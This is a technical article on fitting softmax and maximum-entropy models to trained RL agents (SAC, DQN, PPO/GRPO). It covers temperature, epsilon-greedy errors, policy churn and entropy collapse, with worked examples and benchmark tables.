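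*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that SAC's performance fell drastically without tanh squashing, possibly because the entropy term keeps widening an unbounded normal distribution.

The actor also learns slowly near the action limits, because the slope of tanh, which is close to zero there, multiplies the gradient from Q. It isn't fully optimised elsewhere either, because one network has to produce a good mean and standard deviation for every state. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) calls the resulting shortfall the amortization gap. So even when the target has a single peak, the actor may not match the best squashed normal for that state.

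### A temperature that training chooses

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of α because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and as the agent improves. The user sets a target entropy instead, by default −1 per action dimension, or −6 for HalfCheetah's six motors. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.089 has an entropy of −1. The target applies to the average over states, so the agent can be more random in some states than in others.

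The training recipe now fixes the average randomness and lets α vary with the task. If every reward doubles, α doubles and the policy stays the same. Training a second agent on a known reward therefore won't give the first agent's β. The tester should read the final α from the saved checkpoint, since the configuration file may contain only a starting value.

The negative entropy target also affects when episodes end. The entropy of a continuous action, unlike that of a discrete choice, can be negative, and the entropy term then penalizes each further step instead of adding a bonus. For a robot with three motors and α = 0.1, the penalty averages 0.3 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever brings a total discounted penalty of 30, which the robot could avoid by falling over and ending the episode. The task reward may easily outweigh this penalty, but a likelihood with a different entropy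 baseline would attribute the penalty's effect to the reward.

Changes in α also affect the critic. In theory, the constrained problem has a separate temperature for each time step, but the program keeps a single value and adjusts it gradually. After α changes, the critic's estimates still include entropy weighted by the old value until the critic catches up. For the three-motor robot, a fall in α from 0.2 to 0.1 should eventually halve the long-run penalty for staying upright, from 60 to 30. The lag is small if α changes slowly, so the simplest precaution is to plot α over training and test a checkpoint from after it has levelled off.

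### Deployment with the mean action

When Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC, they used the policy's mean action instead of sampling, which generally raised the return. An agent deployed this way acts deterministically, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a temperature, although the actor still has one.

The deployed action isn't always the actor's most probable one either. Programs usually compute it by applying tanh to the mean of the raw normal distribution. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.76, which is the median of the squashed distribution, while the squashed density is highest at 0.995. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) notes that Stable Baselines 3, a widely used library, labels this median the "mode". *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) reports that correcting for the distortion from tanh improved performance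 on simulated humanoid tasks.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* also reports a rare practical test of whether such log-probabilities can serve as a reward. It used residual Q-learning, which adapts an existing policy by adding the policy's log-probabilities to a new reward. With the squashed normal's log-probabilities, performance collapsed as soon as the actor began to train, even after the critic had warmed up for a million steps. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.05 around the deployed action instead, performance stayed close to the original policy's. The collapse could have several causes, including the extreme densities near the limits, but it is still a reason to check a SAC actor's α ln π before using it as a reward.

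### Discrete actions

*Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) gives the actor a softmax output with one probability per action. The actor can therefore match a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α) in any state, even if that distribution has several peaks. The updates also sum over all actions instead of sampling one, which removes some noise. In the swerving example with left and right as separate actions, a fully trained actor would choose each half the time, and the observer would correctly infer indifference.

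The default entropy target is 98% of the maximum. With four actions, an agent at exactly this entropy would choose the best action only 36% of the time if it were indifferent among the other three. No action is then rare, so a tester can easily estimate the log-odds from samples. The target is an average across states, so the agent can still choose confidently in some states and almost uniformly in others.

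A flexible actor can't compensate for a poor critic. Christodoulou trained the agents for 100,000 steps on 20 Atari games. They beat Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, in ten games but scored below random play in seven. In those seven, a β fitted to the true reward could even be negative, although the actors may have matched their critics closely.

### Diffusion and flow policies

For continuous actions, recent work replaces the usual Gaussian actor with a generative model. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, while a flow policy learns a velocity field that moves noise towards an action. Both can represent action distributions with several separate peaks.

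Dong and colleagues designed MaxEntDP to fit exp(Q/α). For each noisy action, it generates clean actions that could have produced it, weights them by the softmax of their Q/α, and trains the network to predict the weighted average of the noise. Using more candidates brings this average closer to the exact value. They tested the method on a point that can move to any of four symmetrically placed goals. An actor that always went to one goal would have a projection loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats at the start, but the diffusion policy learned to reach all four.

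*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods with SAC on seven simulated robot tasks. The table gives average returns for SAC, two diffusion methods (MaxEntDP and DIME), a flow version of SAC, and the paper's own method, SMFP.

| Task | SAC | MaxEntDP | DIME | SAC Flow-T | SMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,997 | 3,521 | 2,568 | 3,457 | 3,826 |
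| Walker2d | 4,988 | 5,142 | 6,448 | 5,677 | 6,777 |
| Ant | 5,531 | 5,718 | 7,104 | 5,788 | 7,518 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,617 | 11,282 | 13,464 | 14,898 | 15,769 |
| Humanoid | 5,160 | 5,750 | 11,814 | 9,821 | 10,246 |
| HumanoidStandup | 116,074 | 158,656 | 111,337 | 306,938 | 376,133 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 90 | 119 | 102 | 137 |

MaxEntDP outscores SAC by between 3% (on Walker2d and Ant) and 37% (on HumanoidStandup). The other methods often gain more, although DIME does worse than SAC on two tasks. Some of these differences have little to do with the shape of the actor's action distribution, because DIME also has a more informative critic and the baseline scores mix Wang and colleagues' own runs with published results.

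Returns are also poor evidence of fit. An actor that misses one of two equally good peaks loses no reward, so benchmark returns don't reveal the error that matters most to an observer. Higher scores may come from better exploration during training. SMFP, which has the highest return on six of the seven tasks, doesn't aim at exp(Q/α). Its entropy term switches off once the policy is noisy enough, and another term favours good actions sampled from the previous policy. Other diffusion methods have other targets. For example, Dong and colleagues describe QVPO as making probabilities proportional to Q-values, without the exponential. They also tested a version of MaxEntDP without entropy in the critic, which did worse. That version would lead to a softmax of Q^π, the form that a one-step entropy bonus produces.

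MaxEntDP's deployed policy also differs from its trained one. At test time, it samples M actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value. With M = 10, this multiplies the odds of the best action relative to one of median quality by 512, adding 6.2 to the log-odds. A diffusion policy's density is also harder to compute than a normal actor's, and Dong and colleagues have to approximate it by numerical integration.

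### Measuring the distance to the target

Published comparisons of these agents report returns and sometimes show sampled actions. Apparently no one has published a direct measurement of the KL divergence between a trained actor and exp(Q/α), although anyone with a checkpoint that includes the critics could make one.

Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, derive the maximum entropy objective from a KL divergence between the agent's trajectories and a reward-weighted target that the agent may be unable to reach. For a single state, the same reasoning gives

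KL = ln Z − average of [ Q(s, a)/α − ln π(a|s) ],

where the average is over the actor's own actions and Z is the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions. A tester can use this formula to separate the sources of error:

1. Freeze the actor, the critics and α, and take Q as the lower of the two critics' values, as training did.
2. In each test state, sample actions from the actor and compute the average in the formula.
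3. Estimate Z. With one or two action dimensions, a fine grid is enough. HalfCheetah has six, and even 20 points per dimension would require 64 million evaluations per state, so random sampling is more practical.
4. Subtract to get the total projection loss. Then optimise the mean and standard deviation for that state alone, trying several starting points. The reduction in KL measures unfinished optimisation, and the remainder comes from the actor's limited shape.
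5. Check the critic separately, using the same forced-action rollouts as for Q^π. The stochastic actor has to choose the later actions, and the totals must include their entropy bonuses. Differences between these totals should match differences between the critic's Q-values.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the tester estimates Z only from the actor's own samples, those samples omit the peak that the actor misses in the swerving example, so the estimate of Z is half the true value and the measured KL is 0 instead of 0.69. The tester must also draw samples from across the whole action range. In high dimensions, it also helps to start from random actions, climb to nearby peaks of Q, and sample around each one.

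## Greedy and epsilon-greedy agents

Unlike a soft actor-critic agent, which learns how random to be in each state, a deep Q-network (DQN) learns only values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that value-based agents usually get their randomness from a separate rule in the code. Under the usual rule, epsilon-greedy, the chance of a particular mistake doesn't depend on how much reward it would lose, so both softmax models misdescribe the agent's errors even when its value estimates are perfect.

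### How a DQN picks an action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the original DQN on seven Atari games. The network receives the last four screen images and returns an estimated Q-value for every action in a single pass. With probability ε the program then picks one of the n actions uniformly at random. Otherwise it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. The random pick can also land on the greedy action, so the likelihood is

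π(a|s) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the greedy action

π(a|s) = ε/n for every other action.

The log-odds of the greedy action over any other are ln[ (n(1 − ε) + ε) / ε ], which depends on n and ε but not on the Q-values. With four actions and ε = 0.1, they are 3.6. The four-action agent used earlier to test the fit, which took its best action 92.5% of the time, was an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1. The log-odds between any two non-greedy actions are zero.

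The value of ε depends on when someone observes the agent. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training, kept it there for the remaining nine million, and evaluated the agent at 0.05. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 in training and tested the agent on Breakout with no random actions. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) used 0.001 in its Atari evaluations, which ran for 125,000 steps and so contained about 125 random actions each, or about seven of each action in a game with 18.

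A tester who can't read ε from the code can estimate it by measuring the fraction of decisions in which the agent departs from the greedy action. Multiplying that fraction by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, corrects for random picks that happen to be greedy. Atari agents usually choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between, so the fraction should be of decisions, not frames.

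Q-learning estimates the value of acting greedily from the next step on, even while the agent is exploring, so the random actions don't affect what the Q-values are supposed to represent. Suppose a DQN with ε = 0.1 walks ten steps along the edge of a cliff, where one of its four moves leads over the edge. It has a 22% chance of falling, but accurate Q-values for the route would not include this risk. Boltzmann rationality also uses Q*, so it makes the same assumption that later actions are greedy. The soft-optimal model doesn't make this assumption, so it can be wrong about the agent's route as well as its errors.

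### One β for two kinds of mistake

In a state with three actions whose Q-values are 1, 0.9 and 0, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the best action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. The episode ends after this choice, so the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models give the same action probabilities.

The log-odds of the first action over either of the others are ln 28 = 3.33. The first action's value exceeds the second's by 0.1, which implies β = 3.33/0.1 = 33, and the third's by 1, which implies β = 3.3. A Boltzmann-rational agent would give the same β in both comparisons.

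To find the best compromise, one can use the fact that the fitted model earns the same average reward as the agent. The agent earns 0.933 × 1 + 0.033 × 0.9 = 0.963. The model earns

(1 + 0.9 e^(−0.1β)) / (1 + e^(−0.1β) + e^(−β)),

which reaches 0.963 at β ≈ 6.1.

| Q-value of action | Agent | Softmax with β = 6.1 | Contribution to the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.933 | 0.65 | +0.34 |
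| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.0015 | +0.10 |

The contributions add up to a shortfall of 0.37 nats per decision. A model that matched the agent's policy exactly would beat a uniform guess by 0.81 nats, so the fitted model achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

The fitted model matches the agent's average loss but not the mistakes that cause it. The agent loses 0.037 per decision, and 91% of that comes from the rare disastrous action. In the fitted model, 96% of the loss comes from taking the 0.9 action a third of the time. An observer who saw only the model's predictions would expect an agent that often makes small mistakes but rarely disastrous ones. The real agent almost always picks the best action, but when it errs, it is as likely to choose the disastrous action as the 0.9 action.

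### What happens as ε goes to zero

With a smaller ε the agent makes fewer mistakes and the best β rises.

| ε | Best β | Leftover KL (nats) | Agent's probability of the worst action | Model's probability of the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.033 | 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.11 | 0.0033 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.001 | 56 | 0.018 | 0.00033 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The leftover KL keeps shrinking, but the softmax's prediction for the worst action goes from 23 times too low to about 10²¹ times too low. This error barely affects the KL, which is an average weighted by how often the agent takes each action, because the agent takes the worst action so rarely. If that action does appear in the data at ε = 0.01, that single step lowers the model's log-likelihood by 33 nats and makes a reward under which the action was a good choice look much more plausible.

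At ε = 0 the agent is deterministic and the best-fitting β is infinite. As β approaches infinity, the Boltzmann model spreads its choices evenly over tied optimal actions, while a greedy program picks one by a fixed rule, often the first in the list. So when several actions are tied for optimal, the KL divergence between the agent and the model can stay above zero even if the agent always acts optimally.

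The larger loss is that greedy behaviour doesn't show the size of the gaps between Q-values. Q-values of (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0, 0.9) and (1, 0.999, −50) all produce the same greedy policy. The inversion formula doesn't help, because it needs every action to have positive probability. A greedy policy shows only that the chosen action in each state is at least as good as each of the others. With 100 states and 4 actions, that gives 300 inequalities instead of 300 log-odds, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them.

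Changing the problem and retraining can recover some of the lost information. If the tester adds a bonus of 0.05 to the second action and the new agent still prefers the first, while a bonus of 0.15 reverses the choice, the gap lies between 0.05 and 0.15, provided both agents trained successfully. Rolland and colleagues cite an earlier, more general result by Amin and Singh that a learner that may choose the environments in which it sees optimal behaviour can recover the reward up to a constant shift.

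A finite β means something different for a deterministic agent than for a random one. Suppose a greedy agent faces the Q-values (1, 0.9, 0) in 100 equally common states, and its network misranks the top two actions in one state, so the agent picks the 0.9 action there. The best-fitting β is 46, which reflects how often the network is wrong across states, not randomness within any state. Under the softmax model, each visit is an independent draw with a 1% chance of this mistake, so ten mistakes in ten visits to the misjudged state have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, even though the agent is certain to make all ten. Restoring the same state several times is an easy way to tell a fixed misjudgement from noise.

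Deterministic policies for continuous actions have no density to compare with exp(Q/α), and their KL divergence from any softmax density is infinite. TD3, an actor-critic method related to soft actor-critic, learns a network that outputs one action instead of a distribution, so a tester can check only whether that action is near a maximum of Q.

### The CliffWorld experiment

MacDermott and colleagues also scored ε-greedy agents in CliffWorld, their windy 4-by-10 gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without touching the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

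For each ε, they computed the goal-directedness score in nats per episode, once with the true reward and once with a state-only reward learned by a neural network. Both scores in a row are for the same policy, so its entropy cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the last column gives the difference in the remaining KL divergence.

| ε | Score, true reward | Score, learned reward | Difference |
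|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.1 |

Behaviour with more random actions is harder to predict under any model, so the falling scores, which MacDermott and colleagues read as a loss of goal-directedness, provide little evidence about fit. In the three-action example, the advantage of even the exact ε-greedy likelihood over a uniform guess falls from 0.81 nats at ε = 0.1 to 0.23 at ε = 0.5.

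The difference between the columns is more informative about fit. KL divergence can't be negative, so at ε = 0.1 the soft-optimal model with the true reward must diverge from the policy by at least 23.7 nats per episode. A typical episode is about twenty billion times more probable under the learned reward than under the true one. The actual divergence may be larger, because the learned reward is probably not the best available. For the fully optimal policy, the network averaged only 34.3, while the true reward scored 37.8.

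That comparison also shows how sensitive the fit is to random decisions. Under the true reward, the score drops from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 once a tenth of the decisions are random. The likely reason is the same as in the three-action example. A random step near the cliff can reduce the reward by more than 10, and a soft-optimal model can match the resulting average reward only with a low β, at which it constantly makes mistakes that lose little reward. A learned reward can avoid this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty.

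The misfit nearly disappears above ε = 0.6, but only because the agent and the model both choose actions almost uniformly there. The experiment covers one small grid. It uses ε-greedy versions of a known policy, so it isolates the effect of the exploration rule from the value errors that a real DQN adds.

### Policy churn

Those errors change quickly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared the greedy actions of Q-networks before and after a single gradient update, using states from the agents' replay memory in 15 Atari games. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a common refinement of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a much larger recurrent agent. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in an average state would change a million times over the ten million updates of a typical training run.

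Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

Churn also continues after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agents were arguably playing optimally. Some of the choices in any one checkpoint would therefore have been different an update earlier, but a likelihood that assumes optimality would treat each of them as a strict preference.

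Small gaps between Q-values explain part of the churn. When Schaul and colleagues used a training rule that widens these gaps, churn fell substantially. In Catch, a toy game small enough to calculate the true Q-values, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports churn rates and gaps between the two best actions for six configurations of an Atari agent. The configuration with the smallest average gap (0.055) had the highest churn (11.0%), but the one with the lowest churn (0.5%) had a middling gap (0.180), so the gap isn't the only influence.

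Schaul and colleagues tested whether the swaps were between duplicate actions, such as two buttons with the same effect, by giving an agent three copies of every action. They found no tendency to swap between copies. Churn persisted when they held the training data fixed or replaced the moving targets with actual returns, but it fell greatly when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

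Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, expressed this mechanism in a formula. To first order, training on one state and action changes the Q-value of another by

step size × (error on the trained pair) × (overlap between the two pairs' gradients).

The overlap is zero in a table, where each pair has its own parameter, but generally not in a network. In a simplified version of Breakout, they found that the share of states whose greedy action had changed grew with the number of updates. Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the Q-values of a separate batch of states. It reduced the churn and raised DoubleDQN's scores, which suggests that much of the churn in ordinary agents is not useful learning. They also found churn in PPO, TD3 and soft actor-critic. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), churn was severe enough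 that a PPO agent in a four-room maze forgot part of what it had learned.

Some churn helps the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often learned about as well with ε = 0 after the first 2% of training. When it also acted with a copy of the network that changed only every 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games. A training log with ε = 0 therefore contains actions from thousands of successive greedy policies, rather than from one deterministic policy.

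Churn in the greedy action affects which likelihood fits a training log. If the estimated Q-values fluctuate between checkpoints with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.05, an action that is worse than the best by 0.1 ranks first in 8% of checkpoints, and one that is worse by 1 essentially never does. Churn therefore makes large errors rarer than small ones, as a softmax does. If the errors had an extreme value distribution instead, the mixture of greedy policies across checkpoints would be exactly a softmax, by the argument that economists use for human choice. With normal errors, the log-odds grow more than proportionally with the gap in value, so a gap of 0.1 implies β = 25 and a gap of 1 implies β = 104.

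With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the log-odds cannot exceed 3.3. They would be about 2.1 at a gap of 0.1 and then level off, so the curve could be mistaken for that of an ordinary policy-gradient agent. Separating the data by checkpoint distinguishes the two, because an ε-greedy agent always gives a flat line within one checkpoint.

### Reading the Q-network

An observer with access to the network can recover much of the information missing from the behaviour. A forward pass on a logged state gives the greedy action, so the observer can identify exactly which logged actions differed from it and discard them as random picks. The same pass gives the estimated gaps between action values, even for an agent that never explores.

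The network's outputs are Q-values, which are better used directly as evidence about the reward. If they equal Q*, the reward of an action is its Q-value minus γ times the expected maximum Q-value in the next state. Passing the outputs through a softmax, as if they were the logits of a policy network, gives probabilities that don't describe how the agent acts. For example, Q-values of (1, 0.9, 0) would give probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16.

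With 100 states and 4 actions, the network outputs 400 Q-values. If these are exact and the tester knows the dynamics and γ, they are enough to recover all 400 rewards. This would remove the shaping ambiguity that affects every inference from a single agent's behaviour.

In practice, the subtraction magnifies errors. An agent that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 has Q-values near 100. Errors of 1% in opposite directions in the two terms would change the inferred reward by about 2, twice the actual reward. Comparing actions within a state is safer because an error that raises all of the state's Q-values equally cancels out.

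The recovered reward is also the one the algorithm received. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so their network received the same reward for a prize of 10 points as for one of 1,000. The DoubleDQN agents that Schaul and colleagues studied also had a discount factor of zero whenever the player lost a life, which made losing a life equivalent to the end of the game. A tester who computes Q* from the game score and the real end of the game would find a misfit caused only by these settings.

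Q-values are less reliable for actions that the agent rarely takes. With ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, random exploration picks any particular action in an average of one decision out of 1,800. Churn adds some data by making other actions greedy for a while, but mostly actions that already have high Q-values. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on Q-values for unfamiliar actions because extrapolation error can dominate them. The estimated gap in value between the best action and a disastrous one may therefore be the least accurate number the network provides. Forcing the disastrous action in a simulator and then letting the greedy policy continue gives an independent check.

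The tester can use churn to put error bars on the gaps by saving some 20 checkpoints after the score has levelled off and computing the mean and standard deviation of each gap. In the example with fluctuations of 0.05 per action, a gap has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the tester can't reliably detect a gap of 0.1 from one checkpoint. The average of 20 independent checkpoints would have a standard error of 0.016. The checkpoints shouldn't be too close together, but the spacing needed varies by game. In Skiing, Schaul and colleagues found that the policy changed almost as much after one update as after 100, while in Gravitar the changes accumulated.

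Checkpoints from one run still share any error that training never corrected, so separate runs are a stronger check. Similar scores don't guarantee similar policies, and *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) builds this distinction into its definition of a replicable algorithm. Hussing and colleagues prove a bound that shows why greedy agents are especially sensitive to differences between runs. If two runs' Q-values in a state differ by at most d, and both agents choose by a softmax with temperature α, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2d/α. The difference in Q-values shifts each log-probability by at most d/α, and the change in the normalising constant shifts it by at most another d/α.

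With d = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the two softmax policies differ by at most 1 nat. As α goes to zero, the bound becomes infinite, and two greedy agents can disagree completely even when their Q-values are nearly identical. A tester comparing runs of a DQN should therefore compare the gaps between Q-values before comparing the chosen actions.

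## Agents trained with PPO and other clipped policy gradients

Although a PPO agent's network outputs its action probabilities directly, they are hard to interpret. They depend on which actions training happened to reward first, how often it reused each batch of data, and a clipping rule that treats rare and common actions differently. Without an entropy bonus, nothing in the objective ties the log-odds of two actions to the difference in their values.

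### The clipped update

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it:

1. The current policy, π_old, acts for a while, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The program estimates the advantage A of each stored action. PPO uses a second network that predicts the value of each state. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage.
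3. The program makes several gradient updates on the batch, often going through all of it more than once. Each update raises the average of min( rA, clip(r)A ), where r = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, usually 0.8 and 1.2.

The minimum in PPO's clipped objective removes an action's gradient when the advantage is positive and the action's probability has grown by more than 20%, or when the advantage is negative and the probability has fallen by more than 20%. At the first update on a batch, the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every action, so a program that makes only one update per batch never clips.

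Many programs also add a one-step entropy bonus. The GRPO runs below have none unless stated.

### How one update changes the entropy

If each probability changes by a small amount Δπ, the entropy H = −Σ π ln π changes by about −Σ Δπ ln π, because the Δπ sum to zero. Writing Δπ as π times the change in ln π gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln π, Δ ln π ),

where the covariance is over the policy's own choices. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves the continuous-time version, which holds for any training rule. For a softmax policy, Δ ln π equals the change in the logits up to a constant, and the constant drops out. A natural-gradient step with step size η changes the logits by ηA, so

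ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π, A ).

With the ordinary gradient, πA replaces A. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to explain entropy collapse, the fall of a policy's entropy towards zero during training.

Suppose an agent takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and only the first earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.22, and a natural-gradient step of 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.478. If only the second action earns the reward, the covariance is −0.22 and the same step raises the entropy to about 0.522. With further steps, the entropy rises until the two actions are equally likely, then falls.

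Collapse is therefore the normal result of successful training. It starts early in language models because pretraining has usually made good answers more likely than bad ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

They also report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. However, in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the same estimate with the true entropy changes in three Qwen models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. They attribute the poor fit to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own token-level formula reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72, but even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variance unexplained. The covariance is a good explanation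 of why average entropy falls, but it predicts the change in a particular state poorly.

Hao and colleagues' formula also gives the direction of the change for each sampled action. An action counts as common if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.61 in a state where the entropy H is 0.5.

| Sampled action | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
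| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

### Several passes over one batch

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They varied the number of updates per batch and, in separate runs, the clipping bounds.

| Setting | Final entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|
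| Default bounds, 1 update per batch | 0.118 |
| Default bounds, 2 updates | 0.023 |
| Default bounds, 4 updates | 0.018 |
| ε_high raised to 0.28 | 0.539 |
| ε_low raised to 0.28 | 0.016 |
| ε_low lowered to 0.12 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

Part of the effect of extra updates comes from more training, since making four updates per batch instead of one means four times as many steps on the same number of batches.

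Reusing a batch also repeats its sampling error. If an action has a probability of 5%, eight samples miss it 66% of the time. When the sampled actions have positive advantages, each update raises their probabilities and lowers that of the missing action, so four updates lower it four times before the program collects new data. However, extra updates don't always lower entropy. Jin and colleagues found that with ε_high at 0.28, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster.

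### Two bounds with opposite effects

Rare actions reach the clipping bounds first. With a clipping range of 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012, while an action with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The upper bound therefore mostly blocks updates that would make rare, good actions more likely. Those updates would raise entropy, so blocking them speeds up entropy collapse. The lower bound slows the collapse, because it mostly blocks updates that would lower entropy by making rare, bad actions even rarer.

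Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards. Without clipping, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged on average. Entropy fell when both bounds were 0.2, so the upper bound had the stronger effect. The table above is consistent with this, since the run without clipping kept more entropy than the default bounds did at two or four updates per batch.

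They also ran a cleaner test with true rewards. After one update of a Qwen2.5-3B model, they made four copies of the entire training state and ran the second update with neither bound, only the lower bound, only the upper bound, or both. The lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update.

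The proof assumes that one action dominates in each state, which is common in pretrained language models. Before training, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of the states that a Qwen2.5-3B model visited. Entropy stayed roughly constant when a network with random weights, whose policy was close to uniform, was trained on random rewards. Game and robot agents usually start from random weights, so clipping may have little effect on their entropy until training has made their policies strongly favor one action in each state.

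*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much entropy can change per batch. If every ratio r stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the new entropy is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. The limit is loose, since ten batches could still remove 89% of the entropy. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limit, because it only stops the gradient after a sampled action's ratio has passed the bound.

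### Attempts to prevent collapse

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on tool-use tasks, and the smaller model also on competition mathematics. GRPO, with two passes over each batch, removed nearly 90% of the policy's entropy. A method that made one update per batch removed considerably less. DAPO, a GRPO variant with ε_high = 0.28, generally kept more entropy than GRPO, but its results depended on numerical precision. Common training libraries round log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing the probability ratio r. The rounding errors are symmetric, but exponentiating them makes r too large on average, so good actions reach the upper clipping bound too early. When the researchers corrected this and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose on one task where it had previously collapsed.

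Rounding also affects tests of fit. In bfloat16, representable log-probabilities are 0.03 apart between −4 and −8, and 0.125 apart between −16 and −32, so a tester should read the logits in at least 32-bit precision.

Petrenko and colleagues also trained agents on one task and then on the other. The GRPO agents did poorly on the second task because their collapsed policies no longer explored. A tester who needs a second agent with a different reward should therefore restart from the original weights. Otherwise the second agent may keep behavior learned from the first reward, and the inferred reward would reflect it.

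*CE-GPPO* (2025) restores the gradients that clipping removes, with a separate weight for each clipping bound. In the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, entropy fell faster with more weight on rare, bad tokens and more slowly with more weight on rare, good ones. With one of the two best settings, the 7B model scored 51.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, compared with 40.3% with GRPO and 48.7% with DAPO.

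Hao and colleagues instead reduce the weight of any token whose entropy is predicted to change a lot in either direction. Their method averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 44.2% for GRPO. They also found that the popular remedy of giving high-entropy tokens larger advantages can speed up entropy collapse, because those tokens' entropy changes most in both directions. Cui and colleagues restrict only the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method in a widely used training library, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which the baseline's entropy plateaued.

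### Reward and entropy can come apart

Cui and colleagues fitted one curve, R = −a e^H + b, to performance R and entropy H in runs without entropy control. A softmax with a fixed set of values also implies a single curve, because raising β increases the average reward and lowers the entropy. Their result therefore supports a softmax description of agents from one training recipe, but only mildly, because many other one-parameter families of policies would also trace a curve.

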